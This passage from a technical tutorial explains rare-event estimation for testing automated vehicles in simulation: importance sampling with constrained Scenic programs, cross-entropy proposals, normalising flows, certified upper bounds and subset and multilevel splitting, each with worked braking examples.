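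The weighted estimate can also be too low. If the constraint accepted 20% of clear scenes and 80% of foggy ones, the true rate would be 0.31%, and the same weights would give 0.16%.

In *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2019), Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues found this mistake in PyProb, a library for probabilistic programs. When a program repeated a random draw until it met a condition, PyProb used the weight of the accepted draw and left out the ratio of acceptance probabilities.

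The tester can avoid the constants by treating the whole sequence of tries as one random outcome and multiplying the raw weights of all tries, rejected and accepted. The result is unbiased because the tester can compute the probability of every such sequence under both programs. But Naderiparizi and colleagues proved that the variance of this product can be infinite. It is infinite whenever the average of (p̃/q̃)² over raw proposal draws, counting accepted draws as zero, is at least 1.

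In the fog example, clear draws have a raw weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and foggy ones 0.2, so this average is

0.5 × 1.8² × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.34

and the variance is finite. If the constraint accepted a tenth as many scenes of each kind, 8% of clear ones and 2% of foggy ones, the failure rate would be unchanged, but the average would be 1.51 and the variance infinite.

### Self-normalised weights

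The usual remedy divides by the sum of the raw weights:

μ̃ = Σ 1[xᵢ ∈ F] · w̃ᵢ / Σ w̃ᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = p̃(xᵢ)/q̃(xᵢ)

Any constant factor in the weights appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the fog example, the average raw weight of an accepted proposal scene is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48, which is Z_p/Z_q. Dividing 4.0×10⁻⁴ by 1.48 gives the correct 2.70×10⁻⁴.

This estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the number of runs grows, but it is slightly biased. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. With a single run, the weight cancels and the estimate is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise, so its average is the proposal's failure rate of 0.2%, which is seven times too high. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs. At 1,000 runs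 it is about 0.1% of the failure rate, which is negligible compared with the standard error.

A more important drawback is that the proposal must now cover everything p can produce, including situations that never lead to failure. Suppose the tester sets the fog probability to 1 because failures occur only in fog. All the raw weights are then equal, and the self-normalised estimate converges to 1%, the failure rate in fog, which is 37 times the true rate. Ordinary weights with the correct constants would still give an unbiased estimate under this proposal.

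Self-normalising also limits how precise the estimate can be. *Importance Sampling the Union of Rare Events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) applies a result, going back to Kahn and Marshall (1953), that the best proposal for a self-normalised estimate is proportional to p(x) · |1[x ∈ F] − μ|. Failures have total weight μ(1−μ) under this formula, and so do the other runs, so the best proposal puts only half its runs on failures. Its relative error for a rare event is about 2/√N, so a relative error of 10% takes at least 400 runs. Ordinary weights have no such lower limit on their error.

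That would be acceptable in most tests, but self-normalising can do far worse when the proposal was designed for ordinary weights. The normal example doesn't require self-normalising, because both densities are known, but it shows the problem. With the proposal centred at 4, a relative error of 10% would take about 890 million runs with self-normalised weights and 450 with ordinary weights, while plain sampling needs 3.2 million. Self-normalising needs so many because the sum of the weights depends mainly on ordinary runs near zero, each with a weight of about 3,000, and this proposal almost never produces them.

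The tester can avoid this problem by drawing each run from p with probability one half and from the shifted normal otherwise, and using the density of this mixture as q. No weight can then exceed 2, and about 1,300 runs are enough.

The numerator and the denominator can also have separate proposals. Branchini and Elvira (2024), in *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings*, trace this idea back to at least 1987. When the numerator and denominator use the same runs, their errors partly cancel, a benefit that is lost with independent samples. Branchini and Elvira keep some of this cancellation by drawing the two samples jointly. For a scenario program, Z_p is the quantity to estimate separately, and the original program can supply it without any simulation.

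### An exactly unbiased product

Writing out the failure rate with its normalising constant gives

μ = (1/Z_p) · ∫ p̃(x) · 1[R(x)] · 1[x ∈ F] dx

The tester can estimate the integral and 1/Z_p separately and multiply the results.

For the integral, the tester makes a fixed number M of raw draws from the proposal program. A draw that breaks a constraint counts as zero and needs no simulation. The tester simulates each of the others and gives it its raw weight if it fails:

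A = (1/M) Σ 1[R(xᵢ)] · 1[xᵢ ∈ F] · p̃(xᵢ)/q̃(xᵢ)

The same proof as before, with raw densities in place of normalised ones, shows that the average of A is the integral, which equals Z_p · μ. We don't need Z_q because we divide by M, the number of raw draws, rather than by the number of accepted scenes.

To estimate 1/Z_p, the tester runs the original program separately until it has produced K accepted scenes, and records how many tries each one took. An accepted scene takes 1/Z_p tries on average, so the mean number of tries, T̄, is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z_p. Inverting the fraction accepted from a fixed number of draws would give a biased estimate, because the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of the average, and the fraction might be zero.

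Because the two samples are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

E[A · T̄] = (Z_p · μ) · (1/Z_p) = μ

In the fog example, a raw proposal draw is foggy, is accepted and ends in failure with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.2 gives an average of 2.0×10⁻⁴ for A. The original program takes an average of 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 tries per scene, and multiplying A's average by this number gives 2.70×10⁻⁴.

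Naderiparizi and colleagues use the same fact about the number of tries. They keep the accepted proposal draws and multiply each weight by two independent estimates, the fraction of proposal draws accepted and the mean number of tries in the original program. They prove that if the variance is finite with the true constants, it stays finite with these estimates.

Estimating 1/Z_p adds little work. The relative error of T̄ is √((1−Z_p)/K), which is below 1/√K however small Z_p is. In the fog example, 10,000 accepted scenes reduce this error to 0.5%, and the tester only has to generate the scenes.

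With Z_p estimated this well, estimating the failure rate to a relative error of 10% takes about 50,000 simulations, compared with 370,000 for plain sampling. Self-normalised weights need about as many, so exact unbiasedness has little practical value for this proposal. The product is better when the tester can safely exclude part of p. If only foggy scenes can fail, setting the fog probability to 1 reduces the number of simulations needed to about 10,000, and the product still converges to the true failure rate.

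### Counting tries in Scenic

Scenic's `generateBatch` function is safer than `generate` for estimating 1/Z_p, because it returns the total number of tries and has no limit by default. `generate` stops after 2,000 tries, and leaving out the scenes that reach this limit makes the mean number of tries too small. If one draw in a thousand is acceptable, the remaining scenes take about 690 tries on average instead of 1,000, so the estimated failure rate would be 31% too low.

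To count raw draws from the proposal, the tester can call `generate` with a limit of one try and record zero whenever the draw is rejected. This doesn't work for a program with a soft constraint, because each call would choose again at random whether to enforce it. It is simpler to estimate two failure rates, one with the soft constraint always enforced and one without it. If Scenic makes the random choice once per scene, as documented, the overall rate is c times the first plus (1−c) times the second, where c is the probability that the constraint is enforced.

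If pruning keeps a share s of the original program's raw probability, the mean number of tries falls from 1/Z_p to s/Z_p. A tester who prunes only the original program underestimates the failure rate by the same factor.

If the proposal program is also pruned, and keeps a share s′, each remaining draw is 1/s′ times as likely as q̃ implies, and the product converges to μ · s/s′. The two errors cancel when the shares are equal. Scenic's pruning restricts only where objects can be placed, so a proposal that changes only the weather normally leaves the shares equal. A proposal that moves cars or changes their sizes may make the shares unequal, so the tester should then sample both programs without pruning.

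Constraints that apply during the simulation take more computation to correct for, because the tester has to run simulations of the original program to count tries. Still, 400 accepted runs are enough to keep the relative error of T̄ below 5%. The tester also has to know what happens after a rejection. According to Scenic's guide to its Python interface, `simulate` may make several attempts to run a given scene. If it repeats a scene until one attempt satisfies the constraints, each scene has its own normalising constant, and a single average over scenes can't correct for all of them. The tester would have to apply the correction of Naderiparizi and colleagues to each scene separately, or allow one attempt per scene and sample a new scene after each rejection. Repeating a scene and sampling a new one define different target distributions, so the proposal has to use whichever procedure defines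 p.

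## Choosing which scenarios to oversample, and the danger of missed failures

The proposal centred at 4 worked well in the braking example because we already knew that failures begin at 4. With a real driving system, the tester has to use simulations to find where the failures are, and a proposal based on those simulations can miss failures they didn't reveal.

### The cross-entropy method

In the cross-entropy method, the tester picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal q*, which is p restricted to failures. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

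D(q* ‖ q) = E_{q*}[log(q*(x)/q(x))]

which is zero when q equals q* and grows as q gives less probability to typical failures. Minimising it amounts to fitting q to a sample of failures by maximum likelihood. At the start the tester has no such sample, so the first fits use near misses. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give these steps:

1. Draw a sample of runs from the current proposal, which is p in the first round.
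2. Rank the runs by failure score and keep the worst fraction, typically between 1% and 10%. The mildest run kept sets the threshold for the round. If that threshold is already past the point of failure, keep all the failures instead.
3. Refit the proposal to the runs kept, counting each one in proportion to its importance weight.
4. Repeat with the new proposal until the threshold reaches the point of failure.
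5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal, and compute the weighted estimate from that sample alone.

The threshold falls from round to round if the score is the smallest time to collision, but rises in the braking example, where a higher value is worse.

Suppose that braking strength again follows a standard normal distribution, the car fails above 4, and the tester keeps the worst tenth of the runs. The proposals are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, so only the mean m needs refitting:

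m = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the runs kept

With samples large enough to ignore random error, the first two rounds go as follows.

In round one, the tester samples from p, so all the weights are 1. The worst tenth of the runs lie above 1.28, and the new mean is their plain average, 1.76.

In round two, the tester samples from a normal distribution centred at 1.76, and the worst tenth of the runs lie above 3.04. A run at 3.04 has a weight of about 1/44, and a run at 4 has a weight of about 1/240. The weighted average of the worst tenth is 3.32.

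In the third round, the worst tenth would begin at 4.60, which is past the failure threshold of 4, so the tester keeps everything above 4. The final proposal has a mean of 4.23. Reaching a relative error of 10% with it takes about 450 runs, as it did with the proposal centred at 4. With 1,000 runs in each of the three rounds, the whole procedure takes about 3,450 runs, compared with 3.2 million for plain sampling.

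The weights in step 3 keep the fit tied to p. Without them, the mean would rise by 1.76 each time the tester kept the worst tenth. After five rounds it would be 8.8, and the proposal would be even worse than the one centred at 8.

The method can also show which random choices matter. De Boer and colleagues estimated the probability that the shortest path through a small network is longer than 2, when each of its five links has a random length. After five rounds of 1,000 runs, the method had raised one link's average length from 0.25 to 1.69 and another's from 0.1 to only 0.13. A final sample of 100,000 runs gave a probability of 1.34×10⁻⁵ with an estimated relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million runs for the same precision. Driving simulations have many more random choices, and O'Kelly and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem in every round to refit their proposal.

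Refitting the spread as well as the mean can make the estimate worse. In the third round it would produce a normal distribution centred at 4.23 with a standard deviation of 0.22. About 85% of its runs would fail, but its density falls off so much faster than p that the weights grow without limit above 4, and the variance of the estimate is infinite. In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove that estimates from this proposal approach the true value as the number of runs grows, however rare the failure. But they conjecture that plain sampling may converge faster once there are enough runs for it to work too.

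### Normalising flows

A single normal distribution fits poorly when failures depend on a combination of choices, such as a short gap together with a long sequence of braking. A normalising flow is a more flexible proposal. It is a neural network that turns a draw z from a simple distribution into a situation x through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the tester can compute the density of x:

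log q(x) = log p_z(z) + Σ log |det Jₖ|

where p_z is the density of the simple distribution and Jₖ describes how step k, run in reverse from x towards z, stretches or compresses the space around the point. Many other generative networks can produce realistic situations but offer no such formula, so they can't supply importance weights.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Rare Events*, trained flows for a scenario in which an automated car follows another vehicle. They started from a model of traffic recorded on German highways and gave more weight to moments with a short time to collision, so the training didn't require recorded crashes. With the flows, 97.5% of scenarios had a time to collision below ten seconds at some point, compared with 4.4% under the traffic model. The estimated collision rate was 1.48×10⁻⁴, compared with 1.33×10⁻⁴ from plain sampling. They needed about 100,000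 runs instead of 720,000 to get a confidence interval of plus or minus 20%.

A sevenfold saving is small for a proposal that makes close encounters so much more common. Ye and colleagues think their network was too simple to learn the best distribution. They attribute the 11% gap between the two rates to random sampling, which is plausible given the width of the intervals. The weights could also have caused the gap. They drew each manoeuvre by rejection sampling from the ratio of two separately trained flows, and used that ratio as its density in the weights. Unless the two flows agree exactly, the ratio doesn't integrate to one, so the weights lack a normalising constant at each of the ten steps in a run.

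### Unbiased in theory, too low in practice

Suppose the car in the braking example also fails at values below −4, perhaps because its sensors don't register very gentle braking and it slowly runs into the car ahead. By symmetry, the true failure rate doubles to 6.33×10⁻⁵. Between −4 and 4, gentler braking still looks safer, so a tester who follows the near misses moves towards 4. A first round of 1,000 runs has only a 3% chance of including a gentle-braking failure.

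If the final proposal is a normal distribution centred at 4, it gives every failure a positive probability, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. But a value below −4 comes up about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. Such runs have an average weight of about 50 billion, and these weights bring the average estimate up to the true rate. In any feasible test, the estimate is close to 3.17×10⁻⁵, half the true rate. With 450 runs, the relative error computed from the sample is about 10%, but achieving a true relative error of 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

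*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its theorem, failures lie above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred at γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the error computed from the sample grows far more slowly and so doesn't reveal the problem. The estimate can miss much more than half of the failure rate. For example, if the car fails above 4 and below −3, most failures are in the lower region, and a proposal centred at 4 gives an estimate of about one forty-fourth of the true rate.

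The problem also appeared in a test with two random variables and two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the regions and reported about half the true probability, even though the error computed from its own runs was mostly below 5%. The method worked well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but the tester has to choose the number of components before knowing how many failure regions there are.

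### Why the usual diagnostics don't help

Testers often judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted runs it is equivalent to. The failures in a sample of 450 runs from the proposal centred at 4 have an effective sample size of about 82. This figure is the same if the car also fails below −4, because the sample contains no runs from that region.

For a large enough sample, the effective sample size is close to N/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between target and proposal. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews this connection. Including the missed region, the true χ² from the ideal proposal is about 10¹⁵, so the formula gives an effective sample size near zero. The value of 82 comes from estimating χ² with the same runs that missed the region.

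The effective sample size over all 450 runs, including the safe ones, is only a handful. This shows that the proposal covers p as a whole poorly, which is true of any proposal concentrated on rare failures. The effective sample size is also the same whether or not there are failures below −4.

The standard error has the same weakness. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives an example in which each run is 100 tosses of a fair coin, weighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The weights should average 1. In samples of up to a million runs, the standard error estimated from the weights stayed fairly small even when their average was far below 1. The paper also proves that a tester who stops when the estimated variance falls below a set tolerance will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however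 hard the problem is. That sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem matters more in principle than as a practical prediction.

They suggest checking that the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is small, for example below 1%. This detects the problem in the coin example, but they also describe a case where it fails. Suppose the proposal picks each of a million outcomes with equal probability, while the target distribution puts slightly more than half its probability on one outcome and spreads the rest evenly. A sample of 1,000 runs almost certainly misses that outcome. All the weights in the sample are then equal, so the largest has a share of 0.1% and passes the check, but the estimated total probability is about one half instead of one.

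### How many runs a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show how the required sample size depends on the proposal. For a rare event it is roughly

exp(D(q* ‖ q))

With many more runs than this, the estimate probably has a small relative error, and with many fewer it is probably too low. How many more or fewer depends on how much log(q*(x)/q(x)) varies across failures. If it varies little, estimates go from useless to accurate over a fairly narrow range of run counts on a logarithmic scale.

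For the original braking example, with failures only above 4, the formula gives:

| Proposal (standard deviation 1) | D(q* ‖ q) | exp(D) | Runs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred at 0 (plain sampling) | 10.4 | 31,600 | 3.2 million |
| Centred at 4 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 450 |
| Centred at 8 | 8.6 | 5,200 | 1.1 million |

The third column shows roughly how many runs an estimate needs to become meaningful, and reaching a given precision takes many more. For plain sampling, exp(D) equals 1/μ, the number of runs in which the tester expects one failure.

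The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when the proposal misses a failure region. With failures on both sides and a proposal centred at 4, exp(D) is about 47 million, but 47 million runs would still give half the true rate. This is because the divergence is an average over all failures, combining a small value for the upper region with a very large one for the lower. Beh and colleagues replace the average with the exact condition that the number of runs must become large compared with q*(x)/q(x) for almost every failure x. In this example, that ratio exceeds 4×10¹⁴ for half of the failures.

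Both results explain why a proposal fails, but a tester cannot use either to detect that a proposal has failed, because computing D or the ratio requires knowing where all the system's failures are.

### Keeping a share of the target distribution

The half-and-half mixture that steadied the self-normalised estimate is an example of a defensive mixture, which also limits the damage from a missed region. In general, the tester draws a share α of the runs from p and the rest from the specialised proposal q₁:

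q(x) = α · p(x) + (1−α) · q₁(x)

Since q is never below α · p, no weight can exceed 1/α. If a tenth of the runs come from p, the largest possible weight is 10, and the test never needs more than about ten times as many runs as plain sampling. When the specialised proposal is good, mixing in p adds few runs. In the one-sided example, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 510 runs instead of 450.

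A missed region is still hard to find with the mixture. If there are failures on both sides and 100 of the 1,000 runs come from p, a test has about a 0.3% chance of including a gentle-braking failure. In the other 99.7% of tests, the estimate is still about half the true rate. If a gentle-braking failure does occur, it has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to more than 150 times the true rate. The tester would notice this and could add a second normal distribution centred at −4. A fresh sample from an equal mixture of the two normals would again need only about 450 runs.

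The runs drawn from p also limit how probable missed failures can be. If none of n such runs fails outside the regions that q₁ covers, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the probability of failures there, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a missed region with a probability of 3.17×10⁻⁵ therefore takes about 95,000 runs from p with no such failure. Importance sampling can measure known kinds of failure with fewer runs than plain sampling, but excluding unknown kinds takes just as many, unless the tester can assume something about where failures occur.

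### A certified upper bound

Arief and colleagues make such an assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity. Suppose each random choice is measured from a harmless origin, with larger values more extreme. If a situation leads to failure, any situation at least as extreme in every respect must also lead to failure. For example, if the car crashes when the lead car brakes at strength 3 and then at strength 2, it must also crash when the lead car brakes at strength 4 and then at strength 2.

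A single safe run then rules out failures at every milder combination of strengths. For example, if strengths 3 and 2 are safe, so is the whole box between the origin and the point (3, 2). Every failure must lie outside the combined boxes of all the safe runs.

The tester could estimate the probability of everything outside the boxes, but this region has a jagged edge with a great many corners, which makes it hard to sample efficiently. Arief and colleagues smooth the edge with a neural network:

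1. Collect runs with any method, including a poor cross-entropy proposal, and train a classifier to predict which situations fail.
2. Adjust the classifier's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. Everything it labels dangerous then includes all the true failures.
3. Find the most likely point in the dangerous region, set aside the part of the region that lies beyond it, and repeat with what is left until the points found cover the whole region.
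4. Sample from a mixture of normal distributions centred at these points, and use importance weights to estimate the probability of the dangerous region.

The network is piecewise linear, so in step 3 optimisation software can search the region systematically instead of sampling it. Step 4 needs no driving simulations, because the classifier decides whether a point counts. The result estimates an upper bound on the failure rate. It can still fall slightly below the true rate through random error, but not because the proposal missed a failure region.

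*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, tests the method on four problems. In the one with two failure regions, the upper and lower bounds always contained the true value, even though the training runs came from the cross-entropy proposal that had found only one region. In another, failure meant ending more than a given distance from the origin in five dimensions, so no finite set of normal distributions could match the failure region exactly. Cross-entropy estimates were too low even with 75 components, though their apparent errors were small. The method's upper bounds were valid. In a third problem, a random walk, the upper bound was up to 2.5 times the true probability.

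In the fourth test, an automated car followed a human-driven vehicle for 60 seconds while the human driver took 15 random actions, one every four seconds. Plain sampling with 10,000 runs produced no crashes. The cross-entropy method estimated a lower crash rate with a single normal distribution than with 64 components, which suggests that the simpler version missed some failures. Sampling directly outside the boxes required 5,644 normal distributions, while the smoothed region required only 42. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 simulations, or about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months of plain sampling.

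All of this depends on the monotonicity assumption. For the driving problem, Arief and colleagues supported it with plots that varied two of the first five actions at a time and held the rest fixed. The assumption could easily fail for a car with an emergency braking system that responds only to hard braking ahead. Such a car might stop safely when the lead car brakes hard but crash when the lead car brakes moderately, and testers would then use the safe run to certify a box that contains crashes. One failure inside a certified box would disprove the assumption, so testers should spend some simulations looking for one.

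### Searching with VerifAI and still getting a rate

VerifAI, the toolkit that can choose values for a Scenic program, has several samplers that search for failures. One uses the cross-entropy method, dividing each variable's range into intervals. Whenever a run scores below a set threshold, the sampler raises the probability of the intervals that contained that run's values. Others use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model of the failure score to pick the next situation to try, or treat the choice of intervals as a multi-armed bandit problem.

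VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler uses no importance weights when it updates these probabilities. De Boer and colleagues explain that this is appropriate in a search because the starting distribution is arbitrary, so there is no reason to correct back to it. In estimation, the starting distribution is p, so the weights are essential.

A search can also produce a failure rate if the tester records the probability density that the sampler gave each run's values when it chose them. Suppose the sudden-stop program uses `VerifaiRange(10, 15)` for the distance to the lead car, divided into five one-metre intervals. Each interval has a probability of 0.2 under p. If the sampler has raised the probability of the interval with the shortest distances to 0.6 by a later run, a crash in that interval has a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A crash at the same distance earlier in the search, when the probability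 was still 0.2, has a weight of 1.

Each weighted run has an expected value of μ given the earlier runs, so the average over the whole search is unbiased even though the proposal keeps changing. As before, the proposal must always cover every possible failure, and the tester must fix the number of runs in advance. The record must also include the safe runs, since they count towards N, and the densities of any other choices not drawn from p. If the program's constraints reject some distances more often than others, the tester also needs the normalising constants.

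Bayesian optimisation usually calculates which situation to test next instead of drawing it at random, so there is no sampling density from which to compute a weight. The tester can still use the failures it finds to decide where to centre a proposal distribution, then draw a separate sample from that distribution.

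## Reaching rare failures in stages

Splitting estimates a small failure rate without a proposal distribution. The tester samples from the target distribution p, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, generates new runs from those, and repeats until failures are common.

Let S be a failure score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, with failure at S > b. For rising thresholds b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m = b,

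μ = P(S > b₁) × P(S > b₂ | S > b₁) × … × P(S > b_m | S > b_{m−1})

The failure rate exactly equals the product of the conditional probabilities of passing each threshold given the previous one, because a run that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones. A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ can be the product of five conditional probabilities of 0.1, each of which is easy to estimate once the tester can sample runs that have passed the previous threshold.

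### Subset simulation

Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, obtain those runs with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each run is a random modification of the one before. One of their test problems was a five-storey building in an earthquake. The method works as follows:

1. Draw N runs from p and score them.
2. Keep the worst tenth, and set the threshold at the mildest of them.
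3. Start a chain from each run kept and extend it to ten runs, never letting it fall below the threshold. This brings the sample back to N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the sample fails.
5. Multiply the fraction that fails by 0.1 for every threshold set along the way.

In the braking example, where values above 4 count as failures, the thresholds settle near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the runs beyond 3.72 fail, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.317 = 3.17×10⁻⁵.

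For example, a chain might be at strength 3.3 when the threshold is 3.09. The tester proposes a random step, equally likely to go up or down. The tester accepts a step to 3.6 with probability φ(3.6)/φ(3.3), or 36%, because harder braking is rarer under p. A step to 3.0 is more likely under p but falls below the threshold, so the tester rejects it and counts the run at 3.3 again. These rules preserve the distribution of p beyond the threshold. The starting runs already have that distribution, apart from a small effect of choosing the threshold from the same sample, so the chain needs no warm-up period.

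When a run involves hundreds of random choices, changing them all in a single step rarely works. In Au and Beck's version, the chain accepts or rejects a new value for each choice separately, then simulates the resulting combination once. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) describes this version in full.

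### Moving through a scenario program

For the sudden-stop program, the chain varies the ego car's position, the weather, the distance to the lead car and the braking strength. It can change the distance from 12 metres to 12.8, but not to 15.6, which is outside the range and has probability zero. The tester then checks the `require` line. If the new position is within 80 metres of an intersection, the chain keeps the current scene without a simulation. Otherwise, the tester simulates the new scene and checks its score against the threshold.

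For two scenes that satisfy the constraints, the normalising constant Z cancels, giving p(x′)/p(x) = p̃(x′)/p̃(x). Splitting therefore avoids the corrections that constraints require in importance sampling. But Scenic's sampler draws each scene from scratch, so the tester has to write the Markov chain that splitting uses.

Constraints can also split the permitted scenes into disconnected regions, such as two streets with a forbidden junction between them. Small steps never cross the gap, so the chain should sometimes redraw the position from the whole map. For a soft constraint, the tester can again combine two separate estimates.

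Choices made during a simulation are harder to handle because their number can vary from run to run. The tester can draw a long enough list of random numbers in advance, let the program read from it, and run the chain on the list. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, moving through random numbers that a fixed function turns into prompts.

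### What the stages cost

With N independent runs at a level and a conditional probability of 0.1, the squared relative error of that level is 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N. Over five levels the squared errors add up to about 45/N. A relative error of 10% therefore takes

N = 45 / 0.1² = 4,500 runs per level,

or 22,500 in all, compared with ten million for plain sampling. At μ = 10⁻⁷ the same calculation gives seven levels of 6,300 runs, about 44,000 in all, where plain sampling needs a billion. The cost grows with the square of the logarithm of μ instead of with 1/μ.

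Runs from a chain are not independent, because neighbouring runs resemble each other and a refused step repeats a run exactly. Zuev and colleagues measure this with a correlation factor γ. N runs from the chains give only as much information as N/(1+γ) independent ones, so γ = 2 triples the number of runs needed. Wang and colleagues put the number of runs needed in practice to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁵ at about 100,000, which would correspond to a γ of about 3.4. Shorter steps are refused less often but make successive runs more alike, so Zuev and colleagues recommend a step length at which the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of candidates. The fraction of runs kept at each level matters less, and any value from 0.1 to 0.3 gives similar efficiency.

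A good proposal distribution still needs far fewer runs than splitting. In the braking example, splitting would take about 19,000 runs even if they were independent, while the normal proposal centred at 4 takes 450. Splitting is useful when the tester doesn't know enough to build such a proposal.

### Restarting simulations partway

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces the chain with restarts. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, describe a version for any system that a computer simulates in time steps. The tester simulates N complete runs, records the highest score each one reached, and discards the lowest few. To replace a discarded run, the tester picks a survivor at random, copies it up to the moment it first passed the highest score among the discarded runs, and simulates the rest with new random numbers.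 If K_m runs go at stage m, the estimate is

μ̂ = ∏ₘ (N−K_m)/N × (fraction of the final runs that fail)

The simulator must be able to save and restore its complete state, including that of the driving software. Some randomness must also remain after the restart so that the copies can end differently. In the sudden-stop program, Scenic draws the braking strength once, so every copy made after that point brakes equally hard unless the tester redraws it. Sensor noise is drawn at every step, so it still varies between copies and gives them different endings. Restarts don't create new starting scenes, so after many stages the whole sample may descend from a few of the original ones.

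### Which versions are unbiased

With thresholds fixed in advance, the product is unbiased if a test in which no run reaches the next threshold counts as zero. *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) credits the proof to Cérou and colleagues (2012), who also showed that choosing the thresholds adaptively, from the same runs, introduces a bias of order 1/N. According to *Rare event probability estimation for groundwater inverse problems* (2024), this bias is upward and becomes negligible compared with the variance as N grows. To remove it, a tester can take the thresholds from one test and repeat the test with them fixed. Cérou and Guyader (2014) proved in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* that, for large samples, adaptive thresholds are as precise as the best fixed ones.

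Some adaptive schemes are unbiased. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved this for an ideal version in which every replacement is an exact draw from beyond the threshold. The 2015 paper extended the result to restarted simulations, for any score and any number of runs.

The 2015 proof requires the software to discard every run tied at the threshold. Ties are common because copies share part of their history. In a test with a true probability of 1.2×10⁻¹⁰, a version that always discarded exactly one run gave an average of 1.4×10⁻¹², more than 80 times too low. The correct version gave the right average even with ten runs per test, although showing this took millions of tests.

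Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, questions the large-sample arguments for subset simulation because they lack explicit error bounds and a bias at one level could grow at the next. Breitung also repeated a standard example 500 times and found the estimates strongly skewed, so the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is misleading. The logarithms of the estimates were close to normal, so an interval calculated on that scale makes more sense.

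### When the score misleads

Splitting depends on a score that gives some warning of failure. Suppose the score separates the most dangerous 1% of runs, but one in a thousand of those then fails without any further change in the score, perhaps because a detector overlooks a pedestrian. The failure rate is again 10⁻⁵. Two stages of 0.1 reach the dangerous runs, but the one-in-a-thousand chance of failure among them has to be estimated by plain sampling, which takes about 100,000 runs for a relative error of 10%. If the score is the same for every safe run, splitting has no intermediate stages to use and saves no runs over plain sampling.

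A score can also direct sampling away from the main route to failure. In Breitung's example, there are two random choices, both standard normal, and the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. More than 99% of failures come from the first. But the score rises slowly with the first choice until 3.5, then steeply, while it rises quickly at moderate values of the second choice and slowly after that. The early runs that score closest to failure are therefore nearly all approaching it through the second choice.

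In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran subset simulation on this example 100 times, with 500 runs per level. Almost no single test came near the true probability of 3.2×10⁻⁵, although the average over all 100 was reasonably close, at 2.4×10⁻⁵. In 77 tests, the method never reached the main failure region and its estimate was far too low. The other 23 estimates must therefore have averaged about 10⁻⁴.

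Even with a fair score, chains can stay in one failure region. Suppose the car fails both above 4 and below −4, and the score is the distance from zero. The first sample then has starting runs on both sides, but chains with short steps don't cross between them. Each side's share of the sample therefore depends on how many starting runs it happened to get, and a small region can lose all its runs. If gentle braking looks safe until −4, splitting is likely to miss that side, as importance sampling did.

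Kinnear and DiazDelaO divide the space into regions whenever the sample suggests it and continue separately in each, keeping the worst runs from every region instead of the worst overall. This makes missing a region less likely. Another check is to repeat the test with different scores. Bréhier and colleagues tried three scores on a simulated particle that could reach its destination by either of two channels. All three estimates were unbiased, but their confidence intervals disagreed until the number of repetitions was very large. In the hardest case, six million repetitions were not enough to bring them into agreement. Such disagreement is a clear warning, but scores that miss the same region can produce matching estimates that are wrong.

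### Scores from temporal logic

In statistical model checking, researchers simulate a formal model of a system to estimate how often it meets a specification. They call the staged method importance splitting and the score an importance function. Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, derive the score automatically by searching backwards from the failure states and counting the fewest steps from each state to failure. They also account for timers, such as how long a component under repair will be out of action, and stop any run that can no longer fail before the deadline.

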